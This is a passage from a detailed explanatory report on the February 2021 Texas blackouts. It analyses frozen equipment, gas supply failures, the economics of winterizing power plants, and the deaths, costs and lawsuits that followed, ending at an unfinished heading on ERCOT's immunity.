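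The same kinds of equipment froze in February 2021 as in 1989 and 2011. In ERCOT, frozen transmitters, sensing lines and other instruments accounted for 34.5 percent of the capacity lost to freezing, and ice on turbine blades for 32 percent, according to FERC and NERC. A coal unit tripped while producing 577 MW because frozen sensing lines gave a false high-water reading, as had happened at JK Spruce Unit 2 in 2011. A 749 MW gas plant could not start because valves and drain lines on its auxiliary boilers had frozen. Chunks of ice broke a fan at another gas unit.

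A count of failures gives a small reduction in a plant's capacity the same weight as the loss of a large plant. FERC and NERC also published the megawatts unavailable in ERCOT at several times, which show the causes more clearly.

| Cause, ERCOT only (nameplate MW) | Feb. 14, 12 a.m. | Feb. 15, 12 a.m. | Feb. 15, noon | Feb. 16, 5 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 13,712 | 17,308 | 29,680 | 26,918 |
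| Fuel | 4,259 | 2,435 | 4,194 | 6,746 |
| Mechanical or electrical | 4,675 | 5,659 | 7,432 | 8,038 |
| Other unplanned | 238 | 1,015 | 3,617 | 1,598 |
| Scheduled work | 1,859 | 1,859 | 1,859 | 1,812 |
| Total | 24,743 | 28,276 | 46,782 | 45,112 |

### How gas and power failed together

At its lowest point, Texas gas production was 70 percent below its January average, compared with 22 percent in the 2011 freeze. Less gas reached the processing plants, which remove liquids such as propane before the gas enters the pipelines. Some of those plants also froze or lost power. Pipelines mostly kept working, but they had less gas to carry.

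The blackouts then made the gas shortage worse, because the companies shedding load cut power to some wells, gathering lines and processing plants. Local utilities listed a gas facility as one to spare only if its owner had told them it was critical. None of the gas producers that FERC and NERC sampled had done so for any site on grid power, and only 8 percent of the processing plants had that status.

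The state's own application form excluded "field services", and FERC and NERC thought this wording could have deterred producers from asking for protection from power cuts. ERCOT did not foresee the problem because the local companies chose which circuits to cut. When the grid lost plants, operators cut power to save it, and some of those cuts created a loop by reducing the fuel for the remaining plants.

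The gas shortage began before the power cuts, so the feedback loop between them did not start it. Across the region, 60 percent of the gas-fired units that ran short of gas had already lost output by February 14, before grid operators cut power to any customers. FERC and NERC attributed 58 percent of the lost gas production to freezing and weather, including icy roads and wells that owners had closed as a precaution. FERC (2021) put that share at 43.3 percent in its summary of the findings. Federal estimates of the share caused by lost power range from 21.5 to 23.5 percent.

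Even the share attributed to lost power overstates the effect of load shedding, because ice also brought down power lines. Producers reported by "gas day", which runs from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m., so investigators could not separate the hours before the first load shed from those after it. They concluded that the extent of the damage from load shedding was unknown.

Access to the remaining gas depended on both plants' contracts and state rules. Only 29 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel-related outages had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport. In an emergency, Texas rules also put homes, hospitals and schools ahead of power plants. A firm contract helped but did not guarantee fuel. Of the 25 units in ERCOT and SPP that lost output at 9 a.m. on February 13, as a new gas day began, 17 had firm arrangements for at least part of their supply.

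### Frozen plants or missing gas

Plant owners and the PUCT share responsibility with gas producers and the Railroad Commission if the fuel supply was to blame, but not if the plants themselves were. The data for ERCOT support the view that frozen plants mattered more, at least when the crisis began. Unavailable capacity rose by 18,506 MW in the first twelve hours of February 15, and freezing accounted for two thirds of the increase and fuel for less than a tenth. Some of the frozen capacity may have been wind farms, which would have produced much less than their nameplate capacity even if they had not frozen.

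The regional numbers make gas look more important because they include SPP, where gas supply problems were the largest cause of lost capacity. Many of SPP's plants are in northern states and enclosed in buildings, so they were less likely to freeze.

*Texas grid reforms must not overlook natural gas supply*, by the think tank R Street, makes the best case for blaming the gas supply. It argues that the 31 percent figure could understate the fuel problem, because some frozen plants might have had no gas even if their equipment had worked. This is plausible, but FERC and NERC recorded why each unit failed, which doesn't show whether a frozen unit would otherwise have had fuel. Frozen plants also left more gas for the others. If owners had winterized every plant but producers had left the wells unprotected, more plants would have competed for the same shrinking supply.

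Fuel shortages in ERCOT also grew after the first day, reaching 6,746 MW by the evening of February 16. In *Never Again*, six former Texas regulators and advisers (Wood, Gee and colleagues, 2021) argued that winterizing power plants would not help if the wells, processing plants and pipelines that supply them remained unprotected. Strictly, this goes too far, since protected coal and nuclear units would have helped regardless of the gas supply, and many gas plants did get fuel. But protecting only the power plants would have left a serious weakness.

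### The claim that wind power was to blame

Some accounts still blame wind power. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026), a review of energy network research, describes the loss of 8,000 to 20,000 MW of wind power as the trigger and a primary cause of the blackout.

*Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) found that wind farms began to fail much earlier than thermal plants (those running on gas, coal or nuclear fuel), and at higher temperatures. Ice on turbine blades accounted for about a third of the capacity that ERCOT lost to freezing.

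The timing does not support the claim that iced wind turbines triggered the emergency. Most of them had stopped by February 10, and ERCOT met record demand without them on February 14. The emergency began that night, when other plants failed.

The size of the wind loss also depends on the baseline, because planners do not count on a wind farm's full nameplate capacity. ERCOT had expected 7,070 MW from wind at the winter peak. During the load shed, wind output averaged about 4,000 MW less than that, and at its lowest it was about 6,600 MW less. Low wind speeds caused part of the shortfall, and ice caused the rest. If wind farms had met ERCOT's expectation throughout, operators would still have had to shed at least 13,000 MW at the worst point.

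Thermal plant failures contributed much more to the shortage than wind did. Wood and colleagues found that 46 percent of ERCOT's thermal capacity was unavailable or failed, and that gas plants lost the most, 26,000 MW including units out for maintenance. They also wrote that wind and solar did better than ERCOT had projected, but they used a projection of only 963 MW for both. Wind fell short of the 7,070 MW that FERC and NERC took from ERCOT's winter assessment, which added to the shortage.

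### What the 2011 advice would have prevented

FERC and NERC counted 26 units in ERCOT that still had no winterization plan in February 2021, though another part of their report gives 35. The 26 units had a combined capacity of 3,675 MW, about an eighth of what ERCOT lost to freezing at the worst point, so they explain little of the disaster. Most of the plants that froze had a plan, and about 82 percent of the companies that filed ERCOT's winter declaration had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing.

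Across the region, 81 percent of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated ambient design temperature. Some owners may have let their freeze protection deteriorate. Others may have relied on a design temperature that ignored wind and freezing rain, both of which can stop a plant at a temperature it would survive in dry, still air. The 2011 advice had covered both upkeep and wind, but more than 40 percent of the owners and operators questioned in ERCOT and MISO South said they had not adopted specific recommendations from the 2011 report or NERC's guideline.

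Owners could have prevented many of the failures of sensing lines, transmitters, valves and water pipes by following the 2011 advice. Frozen instruments accounted for 34.5 percent of the capacity lost to freezing over the whole event. If their share was the same at noon on February 15, they accounted for roughly 10,000 MW, half of the largest load shed. The true figure could be lower, because iced wind farms may have made up more of the total then.

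The 2011 recommendations would have done little about ice on turbine blades, since none of those that FERC and NERC later listed as relevant dealt with it. Other turbines stopped because their controls shut them down below a set temperature, which was 5°F for turbines at one 230 MW wind farm. Manufacturers sold cold weather packages that lowered this limit, but owners in ERCOT typically did not buy them. An owner who followed the 2011 advice to design new plants for the record low might have bought the package, but that advice did not cover older wind farms.

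The advice would have helped with only part of the gas problem. FERC and NERC had asked grid companies to review gas facilities, and that review could have kept power on at some of the wells and processing plants that lost it in 2021. It would not have stopped wells from freezing, and the advice on winterizing them was too vague to help much. FERC and NERC had also advised ERCOT to allow for gas curtailments when estimating how much power plants could produce. This would have given operators more realistic estimates but would not have increased the gas supply.

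FERC and NERC estimated that protecting instruments and turbine blades could have reduced ERCOT's freeze-related losses by 67 percent. FERC's summary left out "freeze-related" and said the measures could have reduced outages by that amount, which makes the benefit sound larger. The estimate assumes that a plant saved from one frozen part would not have stopped for another reason, such as a frozen valve or a lack of gas. Almost half of the estimated reduction comes from preventing blade icing, which the 2011 advice did not cover.

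### How much load shed winterization could have avoided

*An Open-source Model for Simulation and Corrective Measure Assessment* (2021) simulated the Texas grid during the blackout, then repeated the simulation with 20, 40 and 60 percent of the generating units winterized. In the original simulation, customers went without 929.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. With 60 percent of units winterized, a capacity of 65,100 MW, the shortage fell 96 percent, to 40.8 GWh.

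The benefit per plant depended on the plant's fuel and location, so the researchers also tested smaller programs for particular types of plant in particular regions. They found that new transmission links and voluntary cuts in demand could reduce the remaining shortage.

*Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* simulated a peak shortage of 24,000 MW and 107 hours with some unmet demand, both higher than in the load shedding ERCOT ordered. The researchers based these values on their own estimate of demand and warned that the values might differ from ERCOT's reports.

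The 96 percent reduction is best read as an upper limit. Achieving it would require winterizing most of the fleet, and the winterized gas plants would have needed fuel when Texas was producing less than a third of its usual gas.

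## Whether winterizing paid for a power plant owner

Regulators who left winterization to plant owners could argue that no rule was needed because high prices during a shortage already gave owners a reason to keep their plants running. Quanta Technology made this argument to the PUCT in 2012, but also wrote that "more impetus may be needed" to make good winter practices permanent.

### The price cap and the value of lost load

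In most hours, the running cost of the most expensive plant needed sets the price of power. In a shortage, every available plant is running, so no plant's cost can set the price. Economists say the price should then equal the value of lost load, which is what customers lose for each megawatt-hour (MWh) they go without. At that price, an owner who keeps a plant running would earn what customers gain from having the power, and so would spend as much on winterization as it is worth to customers.

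ERCOT's price cap rose from $3,000 to $4,500 per MWh in August 2012 and was $9,000 by February 2021, the same figure ERCOT used as its value of lost load. By then the price rose automatically as spare capacity shrank, a rule that *Profitability and investment risk of Texan power system winterization* (Gruber, Gauster and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. The price began rising when spare capacity fell below 8,000 MW and reached the cap at 2,000 MW, so plants could earn $9,000 per MWh shortly before blackouts as well as during them.

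Estimates of the true value of power lost in an outage differ widely. In *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization* (April 2021), Golding, Kumar and Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used economic output, electricity use and retail prices to put it at $6,733 per MWh for firms and $117.60 for households. The household figure is about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what a Texas family usually pays for power, and it leaves out what the family loses when the house freezes.

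Gruber and colleagues instead divided an estimate of the total social cost of the 2021 blackouts, $130 billion, by the electricity that customers went without. They got about $87,000 per MWh, almost ten times the $9,000 price cap. Much of the gap comes from the length of the outage. A firm that loses power for an hour loses some output, but a home without heat for three days may also have burst pipes, and its occupants may die. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, an owner who was paid the cap received about a tenth of what the electricity was worth to customers.

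### The sum for a 100 MW plant

An owner can estimate the yearly gain from winterizing a 100 MW plant with one formula:

Expected yearly gain = p × q × H × 100 MW × (P − c)

Here p is the chance of a severe freeze in a given year, and q is the chance that the plant would run if winterized but freeze if not. H is the number of hours at the price cap, P is the cap, and c is the fuel cost per MWh.

In the example below, p is 1 in 16, the rate of cold-weather blackouts a planner could have counted at the end of 2020. q is 1 in 4, because freezing had disabled about a quarter of ERCOT's nameplate capacity at noon on February 15, 2021. The short event lasts 8 hours, an assumed figure for a one-day emergency like February 2, 2011. The long event lasts 70 hours, about as long as the load shed in 2021. Fuel costs an assumed $100 per MWh.

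At the $9,000 cap, a plant that runs all 70 hours earns 70 × 100 × $8,900, or $62.3 million. Multiplying by 1/4 and then by 1/16 gives an expected gain of about $973,000 a year.

| Price cap per MWh | In force | Expected yearly gain, 8-hour event | Expected yearly gain, 70-hour event |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | February 2011 | $36,000 | $317,000 |
| $4,500 | From August 2012 | $55,000 | $481,000 |
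| $9,000 | By February 2021 | $111,000 | $973,000 |

To compare these gains with a one-time expense, the owner has to convert them to their value today. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $1 a year for 30 years is worth $15.37 now. The 8-hour event at the 2011 cap therefore justified spending about $560,000, and the 70-hour event at the 2021 cap about $15 million.

The second figure is too high, because long freezes are rarer than short ones. Gruber and colleagues estimate that a freeze as long as the one in 2021 happens once in 37 years. At that rate, the $15 million falls to about $6.5 million.

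### What winterizing costs

Few cost figures have been published, and they cover very different amounts of work. Golding and colleagues took their figures from the federal inquiry into the 2011 freeze. Gruber and colleagues gave costs per gigawatt (1,000 MW), which are scaled down to 100 MW in the table.

| What the owner protects | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One gas plant, recommended equipment | $50,000 to $500,000 (2011 dollars) | Golding and colleagues |
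| Gas plant, 100 MW | $11 million | Gruber and colleagues |
| Gas wells supplying 100 MW of gas plants | $34 million | Gruber and colleagues |
| Coal plant, 100 MW | $22 million | Gruber and colleagues |
| Wind farm, 100 MW | $6.5 million | Gruber and colleagues |

Gruber and colleagues assumed that winterizing a gas or coal plant costs 10 percent of the price of building it. They found no published estimate for coal, and they took their 5 percent figure for wind from a news report on Swedish turbines. The larger cost estimates are therefore rough, and probably too high for an owner who only needs heat tracing, insulation and windbreaks.

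The cheap measures pay off in every case in the example. Even at the top of their range, $500,000, they cost less than the $560,000 that a short freeze justified spending at the 2011 cap. Spending $11 million on a gas plant pays off only at the $9,000 cap, and only if 70-hour freezes happen about as often as the example assumes.

Whether the expensive measures pay off also depends on what the owner knows. If an owner knows that its plant will freeze, q is close to 1 instead of 1/4, and the gain is about four times as large. A 70-hour freeze once in 37 years would then justify spending about $26 million, enough to cover the assumed cost of winterizing a coal plant. But an owner could learn this only by studying the plant, and the PUCT had dropped its proposal to make owners look for every weak point.

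### Seventy-one years of weather

Gruber and colleagues modeled how the Texas grid of 2021 would have fared in every winter since 1950. They estimated hourly demand from temperature, using a statistical model fitted to ERCOT's winter data for 2012 to 2020. They assumed that gas, coal and wind plants would each fail whenever temperatures fell to the levels at which they failed in February 2021. When demand exceeded the remaining capacity, they recorded a shortage and applied ERCOT's scarcity prices.

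The model produced major shortages in nine of the 71 years: 1951, 1962, 1963, 1979, 1982, 1983, 1985, 1989 and 2021. They lasted 595 hours in total, an average of about eight hours a year. The 2021 shortage was the largest, although temperatures were lower in 1951 and 1989.

To estimate an owner's income, the researchers drew 30 years at random from the 71, added up the discounted revenue from winterizing, and repeated this 10,000 times. They assumed that each winterized plant would otherwise have failed.

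| | Gas | Coal | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue over 30 years, per GW | $1.06 billion for the first GW, $0.52 billion for the 14th | Slightly lower than gas | About half of coal |
| Cost per GW | $450 million, including gas wells | $224 million | $65 million |
| Capacity worth winterizing | About 15 GW | All that failed | All that failed |

By this estimate, winterization paid on average even when the researchers left out 2021. Excluding that year lowered expected revenue by 17.6 percent, but 13 GW of gas capacity was still worth protecting. The team's first version, *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky*, had estimated the revenue from winterizing the whole fleet at $11.74 billion over 30 years. According to *Risk of winterization cost explains unpreparedness of Texan power system*, a team member's account of the research, the researchers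 later obtained ERCOT's demand forecasts for the storm, which lowered the simulated shortage.

The estimate depends on failure temperatures that the researchers set from the February 2021 storm alone. The model estimated that the 2021 shortage lasted 106 hours, but ERCOT shed load for about 70. If the model overestimated the length of all nine events by the same proportion, the revenue for the first gigawatt of gas would be about $0.7 billion, still above the cost. The nine events also leave out the February 2011 freeze, when ERCOT cut off 4,000 MW of demand, and this error lowers the revenue estimate.

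### The Dallas Fed calculation

Golding and colleagues assessed whether winterization was worthwhile for Texas as a whole. They multiplied the length of the load shed (70.5 hours) by its average size (about 14,000 MW) and by their value of lost load, which gave a cost of $4.3 billion. Because they expected such cold about once a decade, they concluded that Texas could reasonably spend up to $430 million a year to prevent a repeat.

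The costs they found mostly fit within that limit. The recommended equipment for all 162 gas-fired plants would have a one-time cost of up to $95 million. Winterizing new oil and gas wells would cost $85 million to $200 million a year. Wind turbines were the exception, because blades with built-in heating cost $400,000 per turbine and cannot be added to existing turbines. The economists suggested blade coatings, cold-weather lubricants and de-icing drones instead.

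The limit depends heavily on two of their assumptions. Valuing a household's lost power at its retail price makes the limit too low. At $87,000 per MWh, the same calculation would justify spending about $8.6 billion a year. Assuming that a freeze causes three days of blackouts once a decade probably makes the limit too high, because such freezes are likely rarer. At once in 37 years, the limit falls from $430 million to about $116 million, less than the upper estimate for wells alone.

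This sum can justify a rule, but a plant owner compares its own costs with its own sales when deciding whether to winterize.

### Why owners held back

In the 100 MW example, the yearly chance that winterizing saves the plant from freezing is 1/4 × 1/16, or 1 in 64. If each freeze is an independent trial, the owner has a 62 percent chance of getting nothing back in 30 years. The average gain is positive because a few owners would earn tens of millions of dollars.

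Gruber and colleagues found less extreme odds, because their model had more freezes and assumed that every unprotected plant would fail. Even so, winterizing the first gigawatt of gas capacity had a 16 percent chance of losing money, and winterizing the tenth had a 36 percent chance. An owner who did nothing risked only small fines and damaged equipment. A cautious investor might therefore turn down a project that was profitable on average.

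Many investors also want a return of more than 5 percent. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the revenue from the first gigawatt of gas fell from $1.06 billion to $0.65 billion, and the amount of gas capacity worth protecting fell from 15 GW to 7 GW. Winterizing an old plant is an even worse investment, because a plant with ten years left has about a 52 percent chance of closing before a severe freeze occurs, if one comes every 16 years on average.

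Gas plant owners also depended on fuel deliveries, and heat tracing earned them nothing when the gas did not arrive. Gruber and colleagues counted the cost of protecting wells and plants together, as if one company would pay for both. In Texas the wells generally belonged to producers, who had no share in the plant's sales at $9,000 per MWh. Three quarters of the cost of winterizing gas power fell to these producers. Gruber and colleagues also assumed that plant owners had hedged against high gas prices. An owner who had not could lose much of the gain. At a gas price of $400 per million British thermal units, a plant that burns 8 million British thermal units per MWh would pay $3,200 per MWh for fuel.

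Hedging power sales works differently. Suppose the owner has sold the plant's output for the 70 hours in advance at $30 per MWh. If the plant freezes, the owner has to spend $63 million buying 7,000 MWh at $9,000 per MWh to deliver what it sold. An owner who had sold nothing in advance would miss out on $63 million in sales. Freezing makes either owner $63 million worse off, but the one who sold in advance has to pay that money out, which might bankrupt the company.

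An advance sale should therefore make an owner more careful, provided the company can pay what it would owe. But some contracts excuse the seller if the plant breaks down. An owner with such a contract loses only $210,000 in sales when the plant freezes, so it has little reason to winterize.

Long-term contracts could also turn the rare income into steady income, because buyers would pay a little every year for protection from price spikes. *Hedging and Tail Risk in Electricity Markets* offers a reason such contracts are scarce. Fuel and power prices tend to spike together, so a generator that promises power at a fixed price may have to buy fuel when it is most expensive. After accounting for limits on credit and financing, the paper finds that generators could require several times the expected price of power to sign.

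An owner also gains less from winterizing when rivals do it too. Each plant that keeps running makes the shortage smaller, which is why the expected revenue in the study is half as high for the 14th gigawatt of gas as for the first. If enough owners winterized, the price would never reach the cap, and the last to winterize would earn nothing extra. An energy-only market therefore won't prevent every blackout, because owners need the revenue from some shortages to pay for their plants.

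Gruber and colleagues judged it unlikely that a large owner in Texas would gain by leaving some of its plants unprotected, even though a shortage raises the price its other plants receive. In their model, this would pay only for a company with more than 20 GW of winterized capacity. The largest of the state's 541 generating companies owned 6.5 GW.

Several of these problems stem from a missing trade between generators and customers. Mays, Craig and colleagues show in *Joule* that a market like ERCOT's will invest too little in resilience if investors dislike risk and cannot trade all of it away. A household that would lose far more than $9,000 per MWh in a blackout would gain by paying a generator to be ready, and the generator would also benefit from the steady income.

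The grid makes that bargain difficult because local companies cut power by circuit in a shortage, so a household whose supplier has bought enough power goes dark along with its neighbours. *The economics of electricity reliability* makes the broader point that a shortage in most markets affects only those who fail to buy, but on a grid it can spread to everyone. Customers cannot buy grid reliability individually, and most of the benefit of winterizing one plant goes to people who paid nothing for it.

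These explanations fit the expensive projects better than the cheap ones. Risk aversion may explain why an owner did not spend $11 million to enclose and heat a gas plant. It does not explain why staff left heaters unplugged or did not check breakers, since that work costs little and can pay for itself in a short freeze. It is also hard to use risk aversion to explain why wind farm owners in ERCOT typically did not buy cold weather packages, because Gruber and colleagues found that they had the strongest incentive and the lowest risk. Either the study overstated what wind farms would earn, or many owners had not done the calculation.

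### Plants outside ERCOT's market

If the market design were the main cause, plants owned by traditional utilities should have been better prepared. State regulators set these utilities' rates and can let them charge customers for approved investments plus a return. The utilities then recover the cost of heat tracing every year, whether or not a freeze comes. In an explainer, the Dallas Fed supports the link with competition, saying that competition helped lower Texas electricity prices but that, without a mandate, owners gave little attention to protecting equipment from rare cold.

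SPP and the southern part of MISO have many such utilities, but comparing them with ERCOT gives the market explanation little support. FERC and NERC found 78 units without a winterization plan, 26 of them in ERCOT and 52 in SPP and MISO South. If ERCOT had 35 instead, SPP and MISO South had 43. Their combined fleet was only about a tenth larger than ERCOT's.

Unplanned outages just before the storm show no clear pattern either. They had already shut down 12.0 percent of SPP's installed capacity, 8.6 percent of ERCOT's and 3.3 percent of MISO South's.

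Neither comparison measures how well owners had protected their plants. A plant inside a heated building in Nebraska needs less of a winterization plan than one standing outdoors near Houston, and the outages before the storm had many causes. Still, a regulated owner could evidently neglect to write a plan. Regulated utilities also owned the Texas plants that froze in December 1989, more than a decade before the state opened its market to competition.

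Two utilities that serve parts of Texas outside ERCOT had invested in winterization, according to The Texas Tribune's *You might have heard that Texas has its own power grid* (2021). Xcel Energy, in the Panhandle, said it had spent a decade weatherizing its plants, and Entergy had improved its protection around Beaumont. Both areas had outages anyway. At one point, outages affected about 33,000 Beaumont residents because demand overwhelmed MISO's grid, where even a well-prepared utility depends on other plants.

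### El Paso Electric

El Paso Electric, a regulated utility in far West Texas whose grid is part of the Western Interconnection, is the best-known success of 2021. In February 2011, its instruments and water pipes froze, and it had to impose rotating outages. Texas Monthly reported that hundreds of thousands of its customers lost power for extended periods.

El Paso Electric hired the engineering firm Black & Veatch in March 2011 to find out what had gone wrong. It then fitted new insulation and heating cables to protect sensing lines at temperatures as low as -10°F, according to KVIA's *El Paso Electric officials say no outages due to weather* (2013). It spent $4.5 million retrofitting two plants, which a senior vice president called "not a significant amount of money", according to Click2Houston's *Inside look at Texas electric company that prepared for February's deep freeze* (2021). The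 Texas Tribune reported that the company also built the Montana Power Station with equipment designed for low temperatures.

In February 2021, fewer than 3,000 El Paso Electric customers lost power, for less than ten minutes, according to Good Morning America's *As Texas debates power crisis, El Paso credits its few outages*. That was less than 1 percent of the utility's customers, who numbered more than 443,000 according to Black & Veatch's *Proactive Texas utility weathers 2021 winter storm decade after freeze issues*. Black & Veatch was describing its own client, but the news reports agree on the outages.

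El Paso had advantages besides winterization. The company could draw on the western grid and owned part of the Palo Verde nuclear station in Arizona, far from the worst of the cold. It could also recover its spending through its rates. A fair comparison would need to account for how cold its plants became in each storm, since ERCOT's good results in milder winters had been misleading.

El Paso's retrofit cost about $2.25 million per plant, several times the top of the range that Golding and colleagues used but probably far below 10 percent of the cost of a new plant. At the $9,000 per MWh price cap, a 100 MW plant in ERCOT would have earned that much in less than three hours.

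Some owners inside ERCOT also prepared well after a bad freeze, including the city-owned utilities in Bryan and Garland. Like El Paso Electric, they had failures of their own in 2011 and served local customers directly, so when their plants froze they had to answer to the people they cut off. A competitive generator in ERCOT sells into a statewide market and does not choose which customers lose power.

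### Paying plants to stand by

Regulators could have replaced some of the income plants earned from rare price spikes with a steady payment. After the 2011 freeze, the PUCT held a workshop on resource adequacy and shortage pricing, and in the following years it debated a capacity market like those several other US grid operators run. It kept the energy-only design and raised the price cap instead.

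A capacity payment of $973,000 a year would match the expected gain from the 70-hour freeze in the example, but it would arrive every year, which makes a large difference to an owner who dislikes risk. However, customers would also pay it every year, including for plants that would have stayed open anyway.

A capacity payment probably would not have prevented the 2021 blackouts. Capacity markets mainly reward owners for having plants, so an owner could have collected the payment and left its sensing lines uninsulated. ERCOT already appeared to have plenty of capacity. MISO, which had a capacity auction, expected a reserve margin of 48.8 percent that winter, about the same as ERCOT's, and SPP expected 59.1 percent. Both still had to shed load.

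To encourage winterizing, a payment would have had to depend on the plant running in the cold, with a penalty if it failed. Grid operators can also pay a plant to be available for a particular storm. In February 2021, MISO paid the owner of a nuclear unit of over 1,000 MW more than $5.1 million to postpone maintenance due to start on February 13. That worked because the unit was already able to run, but a payment made a week before a freeze would come too late for a plant that still needed heat tracing installed.

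Shu and Mays (2022) argue in *Beyond capacity* that a standard capacity obligation is only one way to make buyers arrange their supply in advance, and that an efficient market would have many kinds of contract for different levels of risk tolerance. Mays and colleagues discuss requiring electricity retailers to sign such contracts, and compensating customers for power they do not receive. Retailers who owed compensation would have a reason to pay generators to be ready. In ERCOT's market, a company whose plant froze owed nothing to the households that lost power as a result.

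## Who bore the cost of the blackouts

Texans who lost power bore most of the harm from the February 2021 blackouts themselves. Insurers paid for part of the damage, and utility customers are repaying some of the storm's gas and power bills over decades. After five years of lawsuits, no claim against a plant owner has gone to trial.

### Deaths and economic losses

The state health department counted 246 deaths in 77 counties. It judged that the storm caused 148 of them directly and 92 indirectly, and possibly caused the other six. Almost two thirds of the victims died of hypothermia. Such a count includes only deaths that a doctor or investigator connected with the storm, so it can miss someone whose heart failed in a freezing house.

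Excess-death estimates compare the number of people who died in a period, from any cause, with the number who would normally have died, based on earlier years. BuzzFeed News applied this method to the week of the blackouts and estimated about 700 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. The result depends heavily on the estimate of normal deaths, which was hard to make while Covid-19 was also killing Texans. The method also can't separate people who died for lack of power from people who died on icy roads. Even so, the low end of the range is far above the state's count.

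Economists at the Dallas Fed cited early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion in direct and indirect losses to the Texas economy. The Texas Tribune (2026) mentions estimates above $300 billion. The Dallas Fed range includes some damage the freeze would have caused even with the power on. The same economists' $4.3 billion figure covers only the lost electricity and understates what households lost, so the cost of the blackouts lies somewhere between that figure and the Dallas Fed range.

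### The order that held prices at the cap

On February 15, while millions of people had no power, the wholesale price of electricity fell below the $9,000 cap. ERCOT's software calculated the price from the demand the grid was serving, which left out customers whose power was off. The PUCT reasoned that power was scarcest when operators were cutting people off, and in two emergency orders it told ERCOT to correct the calculation, which raised the price to the cap. Wholesale electricity cost $10.3 billion on February 16 alone, more than in all of 2020.

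ERCOT ended the load shed just before midnight on February 17 but kept the price at $9,000 until the morning of February 19. It defended the delay as a way to keep plants running and large industrial customers switched off while the grid was still fragile. ERCOT's independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, called the delay an error because the PUCT had tied the high price to load shed. The monitor estimated that it added $16 billion in charges and recommended recalculating the prices. The PUCT refused. The Texas Senate passed a bill to force a correction, but the House did not take it up.

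The $16 billion is a gross figure. Many companies both sold power from their plants and bought it for their customers, so part of the sum would have cancelled out. The companies hurt most were those that had to buy much more than they could sell.

### Gains, losses and bankruptcies

Sellers who still had gas did very well, because gas that normally cost a few dollars per million British thermal units sold for hundreds. The pipeline company Energy Transfer told investors that the storm had added about $2.4 billion to its earnings. Michael Webber, the engineer who had defended the PUCT's stricter proposal, pointed out that power plants lose money when they fail, while the gas industry made money from its own failures. This is true of the industry as a whole, but not of every producer. Producers whose wells all froze had nothing to sell, and the loss of their gas raised the price for the others.

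Some buyers refused to pay. CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, argued that its gas contracts with two Energy Transfer subsidiaries were unconscionable. In July 2026 a judge rejected that claim and ordered the utility to pay nearly $400 million, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge rules against CPS Energy in $400 million 2021 winter storm gas* (2026).

Generators that could not deliver the power they had sold had to buy replacement power at the price cap. Vistra, Luminant's parent company, lost about $2 billion, partly because it could not get enough gas. Most large generators survived, but smaller and less diversified companies did not. *Texas Courts Cold as Ice to Winter Storm Uri Victims* (Curriden, 2026) lists four bankruptcies linked to the storm: Brazos Electric Cooperative, the retailers Griddy Energy and Just Energy, and the Ector County Energy Center, a gas-fired plant.

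Brazos supplied power to local cooperatives owned by their customers. ERCOT billed Brazos about $2 billion for a week's power, well over twice what Brazos had paid for power in all of 2020. Griddy charged households the wholesale price plus a monthly fee. This saved them money in normal weeks, but some faced bills of more than $5,000 for five days of electricity. Griddy went out of business within weeks, and its customers were later released from their unpaid bills.

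These failures left ERCOT short of money, because it pays sellers with what it collects from buyers. Its rules let it spread unpaid bills across the rest of the market, but only at $2.5 million a month, so recovering $2 billion would have taken more than 65 years. In 2021 the Legislature authorized long-term borrowing instead. About $3.4 billion covered what gas utilities had paid for fuel, $2.1 billion covered storm charges to electricity suppliers, and $800 million covered unpaid bills in ERCOT's market. The total is about $200 per Texan before interest. Customers repay most of it through their bills, some over as long as 30 years.

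### The claims against generators

About 31,600 residents and business owners sued more than 220 energy companies. The plaintiffs include the families of the 246 people in the state's death count. In addition, 1,304 insurance companies sued to recover what they had paid to 287,000 customers. The Texas Supreme Court sent the cases to one judge in Harris County. Curriden reported that by February 2026 no lawyer had questioned any witness under oath.

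The plaintiffs argued that generators had a duty to supply power continuously and had breached it by failing to weatherize their plants. In December 2023 the First Court of Appeals in Houston ordered the judge to dismiss these claims. It found that Texas law recognized no such duty and declined to create one. According to Law360 (2023), the court reasoned that when the Legislature broke up the old utilities, it separated generators from the households that use their power and barred generators from dealing with retail customers. In the court's words, "wholesale power generators are no longer public utilities".

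On March 27, 2026, the Texas Supreme Court declined to hear the plaintiffs' appeal. It gave no reasons, and four of the nine justices did not take part, according to *SCOTX Ends Winter Storm Uri Litigation Against Power Generators* (Curriden, 2026). The decision ended these cases but did not adopt the lower court's reasoning.

Under the ruling, a generator that did not winterize owes no damages to the people who lost power. The court decided the case on whether generators had a legal duty to those people, without considering how well each had prepared, so a generator that had ignored the 2011 report had the same protection as one that had followed every recommendation.

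The ruling can't explain why owners neglected their plants before 2021, because no Texas court had yet settled the question. It matters more for the next freeze. Mikal Watts, who represents 6,000 of the plaintiffs, said the courts were "almost guaranteeing that this will happen again". That overstates the risk, because Texas now fines owners who break its winterization rules, though the fines don't compensate anyone.

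### The claims against network companies

After March 2026, the storm's victims were still suing only the companies that own the local lines, including Oncor and CenterPoint. The plaintiffs say these companies promised rolling blackouts but left some homes without power for days, and cut power to gas facilities despite a warning a decade earlier. They also point out that one company increased its list of critical facilities almost fivefold within days of the storm's start.

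In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court dismissed the nuisance claims against the companies because the cold came from the storm. It also found the gross negligence claims too weak as written, but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. Gross negligence requires an extreme risk that the defendant knew about and consciously disregarded. Under the opinion, which FindLaw reprints, the plaintiffs must therefore argue that the companies could have reduced the harm while still obeying ERCOT's orders.

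Most of the plaintiffs had filed new versions of their claims against the network companies by early 2026, according to CenterPoint Energy's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual report. The companies planned to challenge those too. The Texas Supreme Court has not decided whether network companies owed their customers a duty, so these claims could still fail for lack of one, as the claims against generators did.

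If the claims succeed, the network companies will pay damages for how they distributed a shortage they did not cause. The ruling gives generators no reason to winterize, because the companies whose plants froze would not pay any of those damages.

### ERCOT's immunity and the price order

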